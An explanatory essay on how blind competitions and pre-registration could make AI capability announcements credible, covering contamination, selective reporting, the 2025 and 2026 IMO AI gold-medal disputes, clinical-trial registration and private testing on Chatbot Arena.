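# Blind competitions as a model for credible AI capability announcements

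## What an outsider needs to know before believing an AI capability claim

A capability announcement is a developer's public claim that an AI system has reached a stated level of performance, such as a gold-medal score on a mathematics olympiad. Some of these claims concern models that nobody outside the company can use yet. The reader gets a score and perhaps a few sample answers. The developer chose the test, ran it, and often marked it.

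Several competitions, including ones in protein science, programming, mathematics and forecasting, have long had to judge entrants whom the organisers do not trust. Many of their rules guard against results that look better than they are, and the same protections are relevant to AI capability claims.

### What could be wrong with a gold medal

If a developer posts the single sentence "Our model scored at gold-medal level," it could mislead readers in at least seven ways, even if nobody at the company is lying.

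A model's score may be inflated by contamination, which is the presence of test questions or answers, or close copies of them, in its training data or in anything it can look up. For example, a model is contaminated if its training data included forum solutions to last year's olympiad and it is then tested on that olympiad. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports that paraphrases, translations and solution write-ups also carry a problem's structure into training data, and that filters that look for matching strings of words can miss them. Even a little contamination can raise scores substantially. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers trained one copy of a small open model on 15,000 clean examples, and another on 10,000 clean examples plus three repetitions of the questions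 from six tests. The second copy scored 10.8 percentage points higher on average across those six tests. On the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics exam, the score rose from 22% to 40%.

Selective reporting means publishing the successful runs, models or tests and leaving out the rest, as when a developer tries five olympiads and announces only the one that went well. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) documents a case on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. A few companies could privately test many variants there and withdraw the scores they disliked. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. If 27 variants were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the highest score would still be, on average, about two standard deviations above the variants' true level.

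People may have done part of the work behind a claimed result, even if nobody gave the model an answer. For example, they may have reworded a question it misread or picked the best of several drafts. Metaculus, a forecasting site that runs tournaments for AI systems, forbids bot makers from previewing a bot's answer to an open question and then adjusting the bot, because the maker's own judgement would then influence the forecast.

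The model may have had far more time and computing power than any student. Contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad get four and a half hours a day. In 2024 Google's AlphaProof, a specialised system that writes formal proofs, took several days over the same problems, as the research group Epoch AI noted before the 2025 olympiad. Epoch's writer did not think this mattered much, because the interesting question was whether a system could solve such problems at all, and engineers can usually make it faster afterwards. That is fair if the claim is about what machines can do, but less fair if the developer uses the word "gold" to rank the system among the students. A compute disclosure helps readers judge the comparison by stating the processing, time, tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), money and number of attempts that a result took. It might begin "eight attempts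 per problem, nine hours, $4,000".

"Our model" can also refer to several models and a harness, which is the software that supplies a model with prompts, tools, memory and retries, and chooses among its answers. When OpenAI reported solving all twelve problems of a 2025 programming final, for instance, two different models had produced the solutions, with an environment for running code but no internet access (Willison, 2025). A customer who rents one of those models without the harness does not get the system that was tested.

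An outsider also needs to know who marked the answers. At the International Mathematical Olympiad, a correct final answer without a proof earns at most one point out of seven. By Epoch AI's count, a gold medal required five complete solutions in seven of the ten years before 2025. If a company employee gives seven points to a solution that the official markers would give one, that can change the colour of the medal.

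Finally, the test may not measure the skill in the headline. Construct validity is the degree to which a score is evidence of the ability that the tester names; an arithmetic exam in difficult English has little of it for a pupil who is still learning English. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of AIME, which students sit without calculators. Its problems therefore use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, and a good score does not predict how a language model will handle larger ones. In a subtler case, AlphaProof solved the hardest problem of the 2024 olympiad, which almost no student solved, by working through a long case-by-case analysis. The proof was valid, but Epoch's writer did not think it showed the inventiveness that people associate with such problems.

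### Why a public benchmark prevents so few of these faults

Most announcements rest on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. HumanEval, for example, is a collection of short programming problems with tests for the answers. Benchmarks guard reasonably well against lenient marking because the scoring is usually mechanical. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that 81% scored at least partly by exact match. Benchmarks guard poorly against nearly every other problem. Anyone can download the questions, so they spread. The developer picks the harness and the number of attempts, runs the test in private and decides whether to report the result.

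*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) gives a clearer picture of how far test questions have spread. Researchers gave four public base models (models not yet tuned into assistants) a few solved examples and one test question, and let each model keep writing after it had answered. Some went on to recite other questions from the same test. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out 96% of HumanEval's problems word for word, along with the reference solutions and, in one case, a typo from the original. When the researchers counted every recited item as wrong, its average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first of the four models to last. That correction is harsh, since the model could perhaps have solved some of those items unaided, but the recitation is hard to explain unless the model had trained on the questions. Two of the other models lost no more than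 1.5 points, so contamination on this scale is avoidable.

Developers can tune a model towards a benchmark without training on its questions, and a search for copied text will not catch this. Researchers tested models on 89 programming tasks from a known benchmark and on versions with slightly different requirements or starting code. Two recent models scored 13.3 and 15.8 points lower on the altered versions. Unless those versions were harder, part of each model's original score came from familiarity with the benchmark.

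Benchmark scores become less informative to outsiders as the questions circulate and more models reach the top of the scale, according to *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026), and the easy questions lose their value first because they are the most likely to appear word for word in training data. The standard remedy is a held-out set of test questions, which the organisers keep from entrants and use only for scoring. If a benchmark maker publishes 100 sample questions and keeps 400 on a private server, the held-out set is those 400.

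Protein scientists had the same problem decades before language models. They used to test methods for predicting a protein's shape on proteins whose shapes had already been published. *Assessment of Pharmaceutical Protein–Ligand Pose and Affinity Predictions in CASP16* explains that this tends to bias predictions towards the known result, even when researchers take care. In *Prices for Ingenuity*, the biochemist David Baker compared it to "trying to predict yesterday's weather". He did not call it conscious cheating. A clever modeller who knows the answer and keeps adjusting will find some way to reach it. The solution is a blind test, in which no entrant, and ideally nobody at all, knows the answers when the entries come in, as when a forecaster writes down a prediction on Monday for Saturday's weather.

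### The competitions

CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, has run every two years since the early 1990s. Research groups predict the shapes of proteins and other large molecules before the laboratory results become public, and independent assessors then compare the predictions with experiment. CASP's organisers wrote in *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction* that they were motivated partly by the number of misleading claims in print, so from the start CASP aimed to stop groups from seeing the answers in advance or marking their own work. More recently, some researchers declared that deep learning had solved the prediction of RNA and DNA structures, but according to CASP (2026), its 2024 round and a later contest on Kaggle showed that the new methods were usually no better than the old ones.

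The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) gives teams of three students one computer and five hours to solve ten or more problems. According to *About ICPC*, the judges' machines run each program against secret test cases, and a program must pass them all to earn any credit. This guards against lenient marking, and the rules guard against human help by barring contestants from talking to outsiders or bringing their own devices.

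The science olympiads are contests for school students, and three of them matter here.

- The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) sets six problems over two days, and contestants write proofs by hand. The IMO's *Regulations* (2025) call for new and secret problems, and for team leaders and official coordinators to mark every solution independently against a scheme that the jury has approved. Those rules guard against contamination and lenient marking.
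- The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) sets three programming tasks on each of two five-hour days, and a computer grades them on undisclosed test cases. IOI rules also cut contestants off from anyone who has seen the tasks, so that nobody can pass on hints.
- The International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence (IOAI) opened a separate track for AI models in 2026, which makes it the one olympiad here with rules written for machines. People may start a run but may not correct it, and entrants must declare their tools and are expected to publish time, cost and tokens. IOAI (2026) gives awards only to models that are open to the public and whose results its jury can reproduce.

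Forecasting tournaments ask entrants to put probabilities on future events, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a given quarter. The answer does not exist when the entrant commits to a forecast, so no training set can contain it. This matters because, as *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) points out, most claims that AI matches the best human forecasters came from questions about past events, and large live tests had not reliably reproduced them. Metaculus also bans human involvement in its bot tournaments and reserves the right to inspect the code.

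Kaggle is an online platform that hosts machine-learning contests for other organisations. Entrants submit predictions or programs, and the platform scores them all the same way and posts the ranking. Its main protection is that the organiser, not the entrant, holds the answers and does the scoring. The IOAI's model track runs on Kaggle for that reason. Each company runs its own model, but Kaggle scores every solution in one fixed environment.

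Selective reporting is the problem that blind competitions are least able to prevent. CASP publishes every prediction, so entrants cannot hide bad ones. But organisers can do little about a developer who doesn't enter, tries the questions privately after the contest, and announces the score only if it is good.

### Three claims inside one sentence

"Our model scored at gold-medal level" can mean that certain answers are correct, that the system can produce such answers reliably, or that it is as capable as human gold medalists. Each claim needs different evidence.

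Correctness is the easiest to establish. A competent mathematician with no stake in the result can check a proof, and whether it is right doesn't depend on contamination, human help, or how much time and computing went into it.

A single success is weak evidence that a system is reliable. If a system solves a problem in a fraction *p* of independent attempts, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A system that succeeds one time in ten therefore has a 99.5% chance of succeeding at least once in fifty attempts. Contests differ in how they treat repeated attempts. The IOI allows up to 50 submissions per task and counts the best score on each part, while the ICPC adds 20 penalty minutes for most rejected submissions to a problem that the team eventually solves. A claim of reliability has to include the number of attempts and an estimate of the uncertainty. Only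 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

Comparisons with people are the claims most attractive to headline writers and the hardest to support. IMO rules normally allow medals for at most half the contestants, with gold, silver and bronze in a ratio of about 1:2:3, so gold goes to roughly the top twelfth. Because medals are awarded by rank, the cutoff depends only on how the students did that year. Epoch AI called medals "a fickle metric" because people and machines find different problems hard, so an AI system can win gold on an exam that happens to suit machines and miss it the next year.

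Even a careful comparison can support opposite headlines. In early 2026 Metaculus gave leading bots and ten professional forecasters the same 99 questions. When it pooled each side's forecasts into a team, the bot team finished 1.25 points behind, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.87 behind to 2.37 ahead, so a developer could truthfully report that bots were statistically indistinguishable from professionals. But when Metaculus ranked everyone individually, nine of the ten professionals finished above every bot, which a sceptic could report just as truthfully. Metaculus trusts the team result more, because in any long list of individuals someone will rank too high or too low by luck.

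### The steps of a trustworthy test

Each of the faults enters at a particular moment, so the order of the precautions matters.

1. State the claim. Pre-registration means fixing and depositing the claim, the system, the test and the pass mark before the run. A dated note lodged with a third party would do: "this model, this harness, one attempt, 35 points or more."
2. Find questions that nobody can yet answer, or ask about future events and let the world supply the answer key.
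3. Seal the test and the entry. A commitment is a published fingerprint, or hash, of a file, which later proves that nobody has changed the file. An olympiad could post the hash of its marking scheme in June and the scheme itself in August.
4. Supervise the run, so that somebody other than the developer can vouch that no person helped.
5. Disclose the compute, the attempts and the harness.
6. Give the grading to people or machines with no stake in the result. The adjudicator is the body that decides whether a claimed result meets the criteria fixed in advance, as the IMO's jury does when it approves the scores.
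7. Announce the result, correct it if it turns out to be wrong, and settle who pays for the test. An embargo is an agreed date before which entrants may not publish their results; a rule that companies keep quiet until a week after the closing ceremony would be one.

Developers announce many abilities that no olympiad tests, such as running a long software project unaided. For these, someone has to decide who will adjudicate, then build all seven steps from scratch.

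## The AI gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad

A contest settles little about AI capability if nobody has agreed how machines should enter it. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a language model had reached gold-medal standard at the IMO on Australia's Sunshine Coast. Both reported 35 points out of 42 and published the proofs. People argued about who had marked the proofs, what the IMO had agreed to, and whether OpenAI should have waited to announce its result, but hardly anyone claimed that the proofs were wrong. In Shanghai in 2026, the arrangements were tighter and the scores were perfect, but several of these questions remained open.

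### Warnings in June

Users of Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs, foresaw much of the trouble. On 28 June, in Jiang's *Blind Speculation about IMO 2025* (2025), a thread on the Lean community's forum, Joseph Myers set out how a fair test of written proofs might work. He suggested that coordinators (the IMO's official markers) who had just marked the students' attempts at the same problems should mark the AI systems' proofs. If a system made many attempts, the system itself, rather than company staff, should choose among them, and it should submit no more text than a person might.

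Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, complained in the same thread that companies were in effect setting and marking their own test. If a system works in Lean, the company has to translate each problem for it, and can quietly try several translations until the system makes progress with one. The company does all this in private, so nobody else can reproduce the result, and it may also mark the proofs if they are in ordinary language. Buzzard had emailed the organisers to suggest an official Lean translation but had heard nothing back. He also pointed out that nobody knew which companies would take part, or which would keep quiet if they did badly. He was nervous about "possible chaos" in July.

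Zvi Mowshowitz's survey *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) includes posts by OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, who said the IMO emailed OpenAI about two months beforehand about taking part in a Lean version of the contest. OpenAI declined because it was working on reasoning in ordinary language, and Brown said nobody ever approached it about a natural-language option. If that is right, the IMO had prepared for systems that write proofs in Lean rather than the natural-language systems that made the headlines.

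### From the exam to the announcements

Students sat the two papers on 15 and 16 July. Mikhail Samin, a critic of OpenAI whom Mowshowitz quotes, says that the companies cooperating with the IMO met its representatives in person on the 16th and agreed to announce nothing before 28 July.

In a statement for 19 July, the day of the closing ceremony, the organisers said that they had invited some AI companies to a fringe event, and that these companies had "privately tested closed-source AI models" on the problems. Gregor Dolinar, the IMO's president, added that the IMO "cannot validate the methods, including the amount of compute used". It also could not tell whether people had helped or whether anyone could reproduce the results. It could say only that a correct proof is valid, whether a student or a model produced it.

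At about six that evening, Australian time, Alexander Wei of OpenAI announced the company's result on X. Wei said the model had worked from the official problem statements under the students' rules and time limits, with no tools or internet. Three former IMO medallists had marked each proof independently and settled on a score only when all three agreed. The model solved problems 1 to 5 and produced no solution to problem 6. Myers, who was at the olympiad, did not think OpenAI was one of the cooperating companies, or that any of the 91 coordinators there had assessed its proofs.

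The students had received their medals less than an hour earlier, according to *IMO 2025* (2025), an account by a volunteer marker. At the celebration dinner that followed, employees of another AI company approached the markers with laptops and asked them to grade their model's solutions on the spot. Myers spoke that night to the IMO's secretary general, Ria van Huffel. With her consent, he reported that the jury and coordinators generally felt it was "rude and inappropriate" to announce so close to the event. The coordinators generally thought companies should wait at least a week after the closing ceremony before announcing results.

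DeepMind published on 21 July, also well short of a week, but its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said the company now had permission. Other groups were still waiting to publish. In Asher's *OpenAI IMO Gold Medal* (2025), another thread on the Lean forum, people debated whether they should discuss the results yet, and Buzzard called it "quite distasteful" that OpenAI had gone first while everyone else waited. ByteDance and Harmonic, a start-up, followed with proofs written in Lean.

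| Company | Announced | Problems solved | Language of the proofs | Who or what checked them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 19 July | 5 | English | Three former IMO medallists |
| Google DeepMind | 21 July | 5 | English | IMO coordinators |
| ByteDance | 23 July | 4 | Lean | Proof-checking software |
| Harmonic | 28 July | 5 | Lean | Proof-checking software |

The Lean systems worked under looser conditions in other respects. The mathematician Emily Riehl noted in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren't Impressed* (2025) that someone had to rewrite the questions for these systems, which still needed days to answer them.

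### Who had agreed to what

OpenAI and its critics disagree about how long companies were supposed to wait before announcing their results. Brown said he was the only person at OpenAI who had spoken to anyone at the IMO. He said that a board member had asked him to wait until after the award ceremony, that OpenAI had done so, and that nobody had asked for a longer delay. Hassabis said the board had asked companies to wait until independent experts had verified the results and the students had received their acclaim. Myers reported a wish for a week's silence, and Samin reported that a date had been agreed.

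All four accounts could be true. One board member may have made an informal request, the cooperating companies may have agreed to more at a meeting that OpenAI did not attend, and the markers may have held a view that nobody had written down. If so, OpenAI broke no promise, but only because it had stayed out of the group that made one. Mowshowitz reached a similar conclusion, and added that OpenAI had failed to honour the competition properly and had given outsiders less opportunity to verify its result. The arrangement was weak because it bound only the companies that volunteered for it, which left OpenAI with two days of headlines to itself.

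The dispute over marking is harder to settle. In DeepMind's announcement, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, Luong and Lockhart (2025) wrote that IMO coordinators had "officially graded and certified" the results by the same criteria as the students' work. They quoted Dolinar, who confirmed the 35 points, called them "a gold medal score", and said that the graders had found the solutions clear and mostly easy to follow. Axios reported in *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) that only Google had officially entered the competition.

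Some of the markers disputed this description. *IMO 2025*, written by a volunteer, called claims of official grading "misrepresentations at best", since asking a couple of individual markers for their opinion is very different from grading that all the responsible officials have endorsed. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* (2025) describes how markers normally work from a confidential scheme, hear each team leader's case, and consult other coordinators and the captain for that problem so that every script is treated consistently. A coordinator reading from a laptop at a party can do none of this. The same coordinator said that there were no formal agreements or rules on AI participation, and no details of what an "official IMO certification" would involve. It was also unfair that a company could keep a bad result to itself when a student who scores zero on a problem still has the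 mark published.

The IMO president did confirm DeepMind's score, and none of these complaints shows that it was wrong. The missing procedure probably mattered little for complete proofs. Coordination is hardest for partial solutions, where markers must decide whether an idea earns one point or two, but DeepMind earned its 35 points from five complete solutions and scored nothing on the sixth problem.

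OpenAI's result was more open to dispute. Its model wrote in terse fragments that some readers in the Lean threads found efficient and others could not follow. One reader worried that the score would depend on how charitable the grader was. The five proofs earned exactly the 35 points required for gold, so losing a single point would have reduced the medal to silver.

Dolinar's two statements are compatible, since he had declined to vouch for the methods and later confirmed the answers. Luong and Lockhart's post ends with a note that the IMO found the answers complete and correct but did not review the system, the processes or the underlying model. The distinction between answers and methods was easy to miss under a headline containing the word "officially". Reuters' *Google clinches milestone gold at global math competition* (2025) opened by reporting that Google and OpenAI said their models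 had "won gold medals".

### How much the conditions could change the score

Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, and a former IMO gold medallist, explained why the methods mattered by imagining changes to the students' exam. The team leader might give the students days for each problem, rewrite the questions in a more convenient form, or allow textbooks, algebra software and the internet. The students might work on one problem together and share their dead ends. The leader might nudge them towards promising approaches, submit only the best of six solutions, or, if none was good enough, withdraw the team without anyone knowing it had taken part. The students would still have written the proofs in every case, but a team that could not be sure of bronze under normal conditions might reliably reach gold under some of these. Tao said he would not comment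 on any self-reported result whose methodology the company had not disclosed before the competition.

The two companies had ruled out some of these advantages. Both said that their models had worked within the students' time limits without tools or internet access, and neither model needed the problems translated. DeepMind was fairly open about others. Gemini had explored several approaches in parallel and combined them before answering, it had access to a curated collection of good solutions to mathematics problems, and its instructions included general hints about IMO problems. OpenAI stressed that its model was a general reasoner with no special training for the IMO. Andy Jiang, who started the earlier Lean thread, was not persuaded, because general training techniques can still produce a specialist, as they did with Go-playing programs. Jiang wanted a paper on the methods.

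Neither company disclosed how much compute it used, so outsiders don't know how many processors each company ran during the exam hours or how many attempts it made at once.

Mowshowitz accepted Tao's objections but thought them beside the main point. He argued that almost any high-school student given all these advantages, except proof software, internet searches and outright giveaways, would still nearly always score zero. This seems right, so generous conditions cannot explain away five correct proofs. But they do make it unsafe to rank the models against the students or each other, as a medal does.

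### What 35 out of 42 meant

Each of the six problems is worth seven points, so a score of 35 is full marks on five problems and nothing on the sixth. In 2025 that was the cutoff for gold, which 67 of the 630 students reached. Forty-five of them scored exactly 35, so both models would have tied with them for 23rd place. In 2024, Google's systems scored 28, one point below that year's gold cutoff of 29.

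Before the contest, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* (2025) distinguished results that might generate hype from results that would teach people something new. Epoch's later article, *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), put the gold medals mostly in the first category and attributed this to an unlucky set of exam problems.

Epoch's argument rests on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, who coaches the American team. An IMO paper usually has two easy, two medium and two hard problems, but Chen rated the five that the models solved at 5, 15, 15, 20 and 25, and the sixth at 50, a level that only two other problems had reached since 2000. Google had already announced in May that its Deep Think system had solved a 30-rated problem from the American national olympiad, and its AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 in 2024. Solving problems rated up to 25 therefore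 showed no new ability, while failing at 50 ruled out only extremely rapid progress. A paper with problems rated 35 and 40 would have been far more informative.

Chen was also one of the coordinators for problem 3 that year, and his experience supports the argument. In *IMO 2024 and 2025* (2025), on his blog under the name vEnhance, he describes getting up at five, jet-lagged, and having a complete solution to problem 3 on paper by six. The third problem is normally one of the two hardest, and he counts himself lucky to solve such a problem in four and a half hours. He knew then that the medal cutoffs would be high. Problem 6 was much harder. It asks for the smallest number of rectangular tiles that will cover a 2025 by 2025 grid while leaving exactly one square uncovered in each row and each column. The obvious answer, 4048, is far from the best possible. Willison, in a note with the same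 title as DeepMind's post, counts six students who got full marks on it. No language model found even the right number.

Epoch's article also goes through the solutions one by one. Problem 3 gives a divisibility condition that holds for all positive whole numbers, and a solver who substitutes different values, especially primes, is led most of the way to the answer. The models did just that. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was already on the market, had solved the same problem in the best of four tries on MathArena, a project that tests released models on fresh contest problems. (Riehl's article says that the public models there produced no complete solution at all, but Epoch and Chen both report that problem 3 had been within reach.)

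Epoch's own evidence weakens the argument. Chen's ratings measure difficulty for people. Problem 1 was the easiest on the paper by that measure, yet none of the public models on MathArena solved it. It concerns covering a triangle of points with straight lines. A person sees that one of the lines must run along a side of the triangle, removes it, and is left with a smaller version of the same problem. The OpenAI and DeepMind models needed paragraphs of algebra to justify that step, but they solved the problem. Epoch's writer guessed that they had simply had more time to think. That may be true, but nobody outside the companies could check it without knowing how much computing the models had used.

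Epoch credited the models with reliability. Each had submitted one solution per problem, and none of the five proofs had a logical gap, even though no software can check a proof written in ordinary English. This is a real achievement, but five problems from a single exam are too few to show how often the models could repeat it.

### Shanghai, 2026

At a committee meeting later in July 2025, the International Olympiad in Informatics (2025) discussed the AI companies it had invited to compete on site. One member brought up the "immense backlash" at the IMO as a warning, and the main concern he mentioned was a lack of transparency.

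The next IMO took place in Shanghai, where students sat the papers on 15 and 16 July 2026 (Shanghai Municipal Government, *Shanghai hosts International Mathematical Olympiad*, 2026). The closing ceremony was on 20 July, and by 22 July two Chinese companies had announced perfect scores. *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Richard Chen, 2026) reported a score of 42 out of 42 for dots-note-3.0, a model from the social media company RedNote (Xiaohongshu in Chinese). Huawei announced the same score for a system called Celia. Only seven of the 666 students had perfect scores.

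The fullest public description of the rules comes from RedNote, in the Agence France-Presse report *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest* (GMA News, 2026). The companies received the problems only after the students had finished the exam, and had to submit solutions within a set time, with no human intervention during the run. The IMO's organisers then graded the solutions. RedNote called this the IMO's "official judging process" and said that no language model had achieved a perfect score under it before.

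These arrangements solved much of the problem. Companies now had a way to submit their work and no longer needed to approach markers at a dinner. A model that receives the problems after the exam cannot pass anything to the students, and a deadline stops a company from running its system for a week and presenting the result as an exam score. The ban on human help addresses one of the doubts Dolinar had raised the year before. But the report of the ban comes from one of the winners, and the news report does not state whether anyone from the IMO watched the runs or what the time limit was.

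The IMO said little publicly about the AI results. Up to 24 July, the news page of the International Mathematical Olympiad (2026) had no item on them and no rules for AI entrants. It covered the closing ceremony, the former contestants who won Fields Medals that month, and OpenAI's offer of free ChatGPT subscriptions to the gold medallists. In 2025 DeepMind could at least quote the IMO president on its score, but the 2026 press reports relied on the companies' own statements.

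It is also unclear who else took part. Agence France-Presse described Huawei and RedNote as the first to announce results and expected that others might follow, but did not list the entrants. If another company entered and scored 30, it could still keep the result quiet, as Buzzard had feared in 2025. In an unofficial trial, Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, gave the paper to four systems, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and China's Moonshot AI, and reported that all four scored 42. It is unclear from the news report who marked their proofs.

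The timing had hardly improved. Newspapers reported RedNote's result two days after the closing ceremony, although the 2025 coordinators had wanted a delay of at least a week. The IMO may have agreed to an earlier date this time, but none of the reports mentions an embargo.

It was also unclear which system had earned the 42 points. RedNote released a model called dots3-note Preview in August, free for anyone to download, and some coverage credited it with the perfect score. Van Weelie (2026) corrected this in *Dots studio releases dots3-note Preview*, using RedNote's own description. The company had built an internal harness around a branch of the model, which generated proofs recursively and used tools to evaluate and improve them. The released model is not the system that sat the exam. The tools also make the result difficult to compare with those of the previous year, when OpenAI and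 DeepMind both deliberately used none.

In 2025, the exam's difficulty jumped from problems the models could solve to one far beyond them. The 2026 exam also had a new limitation. At least some systems solved every problem, so it could set only a lower limit on what they could do. If Das's marks are right, six systems shared the top score, and the exam had no harder problem to separate them.

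## Stating the claim before the test is run

A company that tests its model on an olympiad paper in private can see the score before deciding whether to publish it. Pre-registration removes that option, because the developer files the details with a third party before the run and must publish the result, good or bad.

### What selection does to a score

Suppose a system has a 50% chance of solving each of six olympiad problems, independently of the others. On average it solves three. There are 64 equally likely patterns of success and failure. Six of them contain exactly five successes and one contains six, so the system has a 7/64 chance, or 10.9%, of solving five or more. It would then score at least 35 points, enough for gold in 2025.

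Suppose the developer runs the system ten times and publishes only the best run. The chance that all ten fall short is (57/64)¹⁰, or about 31%, so the best run reaches gold about 69% of the time. Every proof that earned full marks is correct, and nobody has helped the system. A developer that instead tries five different olympiads once each and announces the best score has a 44% chance of a gold.

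A gold medal is also much weaker evidence when developers report only their best run. Compare the coin-flipping system with a better one that solves each problem 90% of the time and reaches gold in 89% of single runs. If each developer runs its system once and reports the result regardless, a gold is about eight times as likely to come from the better system. If each reports the best of ten runs, the better system almost always gets a gold and the coin-flipper gets one 69% of the time, so the ratio falls to about one and a half. Readers can't tell which ratio applies unless they know the number of runs.

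Ten runs would be better evidence than a single run if the developer published all ten scores, because an average near three problems out of six would reveal the coin-flipper.

Real runs are not fully independent. Problem 6 of the 2025 olympiad was far beyond the language models of the time, and ten more runs would probably not have produced a solution. Selecting among runs helps most with problems that a system solves some of the time.

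### What the developer has to write down

A registration for an olympiad claim could fit on one page. Each entry would commit the developer to a choice that it could otherwise make after seeing the score.

| What to fix | Example entry | What the developer could do without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System and harness | This version of the model, with these tools and instructions | Improve the harness after a weak score and credit the model |
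| Test | All six problems of the next IMO | Announce whichever exam went best |
| Number of runs | One run, one submission per problem | Publish the best of ten |
| Pass mark | That year's gold cutoff | Find a flattering description for any score |
| Missing and disputed answers | Blanks score zero; the markers' decision on 1 September is final | Drop a problem on which the software crashed, or count a doubtful proof |
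| Publication | Every score within 30 days, pass or fail | Say nothing |

The pass mark can be a rule, such as reaching the medal cutoff, instead of a fixed number. This is useful for medals because the cutoff isn't known until the students' scores are in. The claim also needs to define "one run", because a harness can make many attempts within a single run.

Disputed answers can leave a score unsettled. In February 2026 OpenAI published its model's attempts at all ten problems of First Proof, a set of research questions chosen by outside mathematicians. According to OpenAI's *First Proof submissions*, the company first thought its answer to problem 2 was probably right, but changed its mind after reading the official commentary and other people's analysis. It thought at least five other answers were very likely correct, and several more were still under review. The score out of ten therefore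 depended on the date and on how one counted the answers under review. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the failed attempts along with the successful ones. A registration would also have set a closing date and named who had the final say on disputed answers.

### What happened when heart researchers had to register

Even when medical researchers publish every trial, they have many chances to select favorable results. A study of a heart drug may record blood pressure, heart attacks, strokes and deaths. If the drug improves only one of these, the researchers can write the paper as though they had designed the trial to test that one.

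A 1997 law created ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register of trials in the United States. It opened in 2000 and is now the largest in the world, according to *Update on the clinical trial landscape* (Gresham, Meinert and colleagues, 2022). Researchers must enter the trial's purpose and design, who may take part and where, and its primary and secondary outcomes. The primary outcome is the one measure that determines whether the trial succeeds or fails.

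*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large trials of drugs and supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 on, only two (8%) did. All of the later teams had registered their trials before publishing, but none of the earlier teams had, and seven of the earlier papers did not specify a primary outcome.

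Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other measure of heart health. If the researchers had been free to choose their headline result afterwards, about half of the later trials could have reported a success, and the drop from 57% might have almost disappeared. An AI developer with scores on 20 benchmarks is free to choose its headline result in this way.

The study cannot show that registration caused the drop, as Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge. Every later trial was registered in advance and no earlier one was, so anything else that changed around 2000 could also be responsible. They checked some alternatives. The share of trials that compared a drug with a placebo hardly moved (60% before, 64% after), so tougher comparisons are an unlikely explanation. But ordinary heart care had improved, which left less for a new drug to add, and the institute had become much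 more involved in running the trials. The fall of 49 percentage points is too large to credit to registration alone, though registration probably explains a good part of it.

Researchers were also slow to comply, even after many leading medical journals had made registration a condition of publication. *Registration of published randomized trials* pooled 19 studies covering 5,144 trials and estimated that the registered share rose from 25% in 2005 to 52% in 2015. An AI company that announces a result on its own website doesn't need a journal editor's consent, so it is under even less pressure to register.

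### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case of selection in AI comes from Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard on which people vote between two models' answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* draws on about two million of these contests between 243 models from 42 providers, held from January 2024 to April 2025. The researchers also sampled contests from the site between January and March 2025 to find models being tested privately. They found 43 private variants from Meta, 27 on the main board and 16 on the board for models that handle images. Google had ten on the main board. Reka, a small start-up, had one, and university laboratories had none.

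The Arena turns votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates each competitor's strength from who beat whom, much as chess ratings do. The method assumes that the published results are a fair sample, so publishing only the best of many private scores inflates the rating.

The size of the effect is disputed. The researchers simulated it but reported inconsistent figures, with a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another. They also entered the same model on the real leaderboard twice under different names, and it scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Two versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release, scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which builds these models and competes on the board. They disclose this, and say they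 began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models was appearing in fewer contests than its rivals.

LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any provider could enter as many variants as the system had room for. It also said that the two scores for the same model were within each other's margin of error. Its analysis found that testing 50 variants would raise the best score by only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the gain would vanish as new users voted on the released model. A technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that the simulation fails to distinguish between picking a better variant, which is part of what a benchmark is for, and picking a lucky one.

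That distinction is right, so the 100-point figure is not an estimate of luck. The reply about margins of error is weaker, because a provider that picks its top score is exploiting chance variation. In the experiment with identical models, the margins were about 21 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 11. With that much noise, the best of 27 equally good variants would score a little over 20 points too high. That error is modest, but it could lift a model past several rivals on a leaderboard where four models fit within 17 points.

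Picking a variant that is really better causes a different problem. The Arena's defence is that it publishes a score only for the model the provider releases. Willison was disappointed by this answer because it did not address the cherry-picking. Providers still had a reason to enter dozens of variants, and the public never saw the scores of the unreleased ones, which would have shown how reliably a company builds good models.

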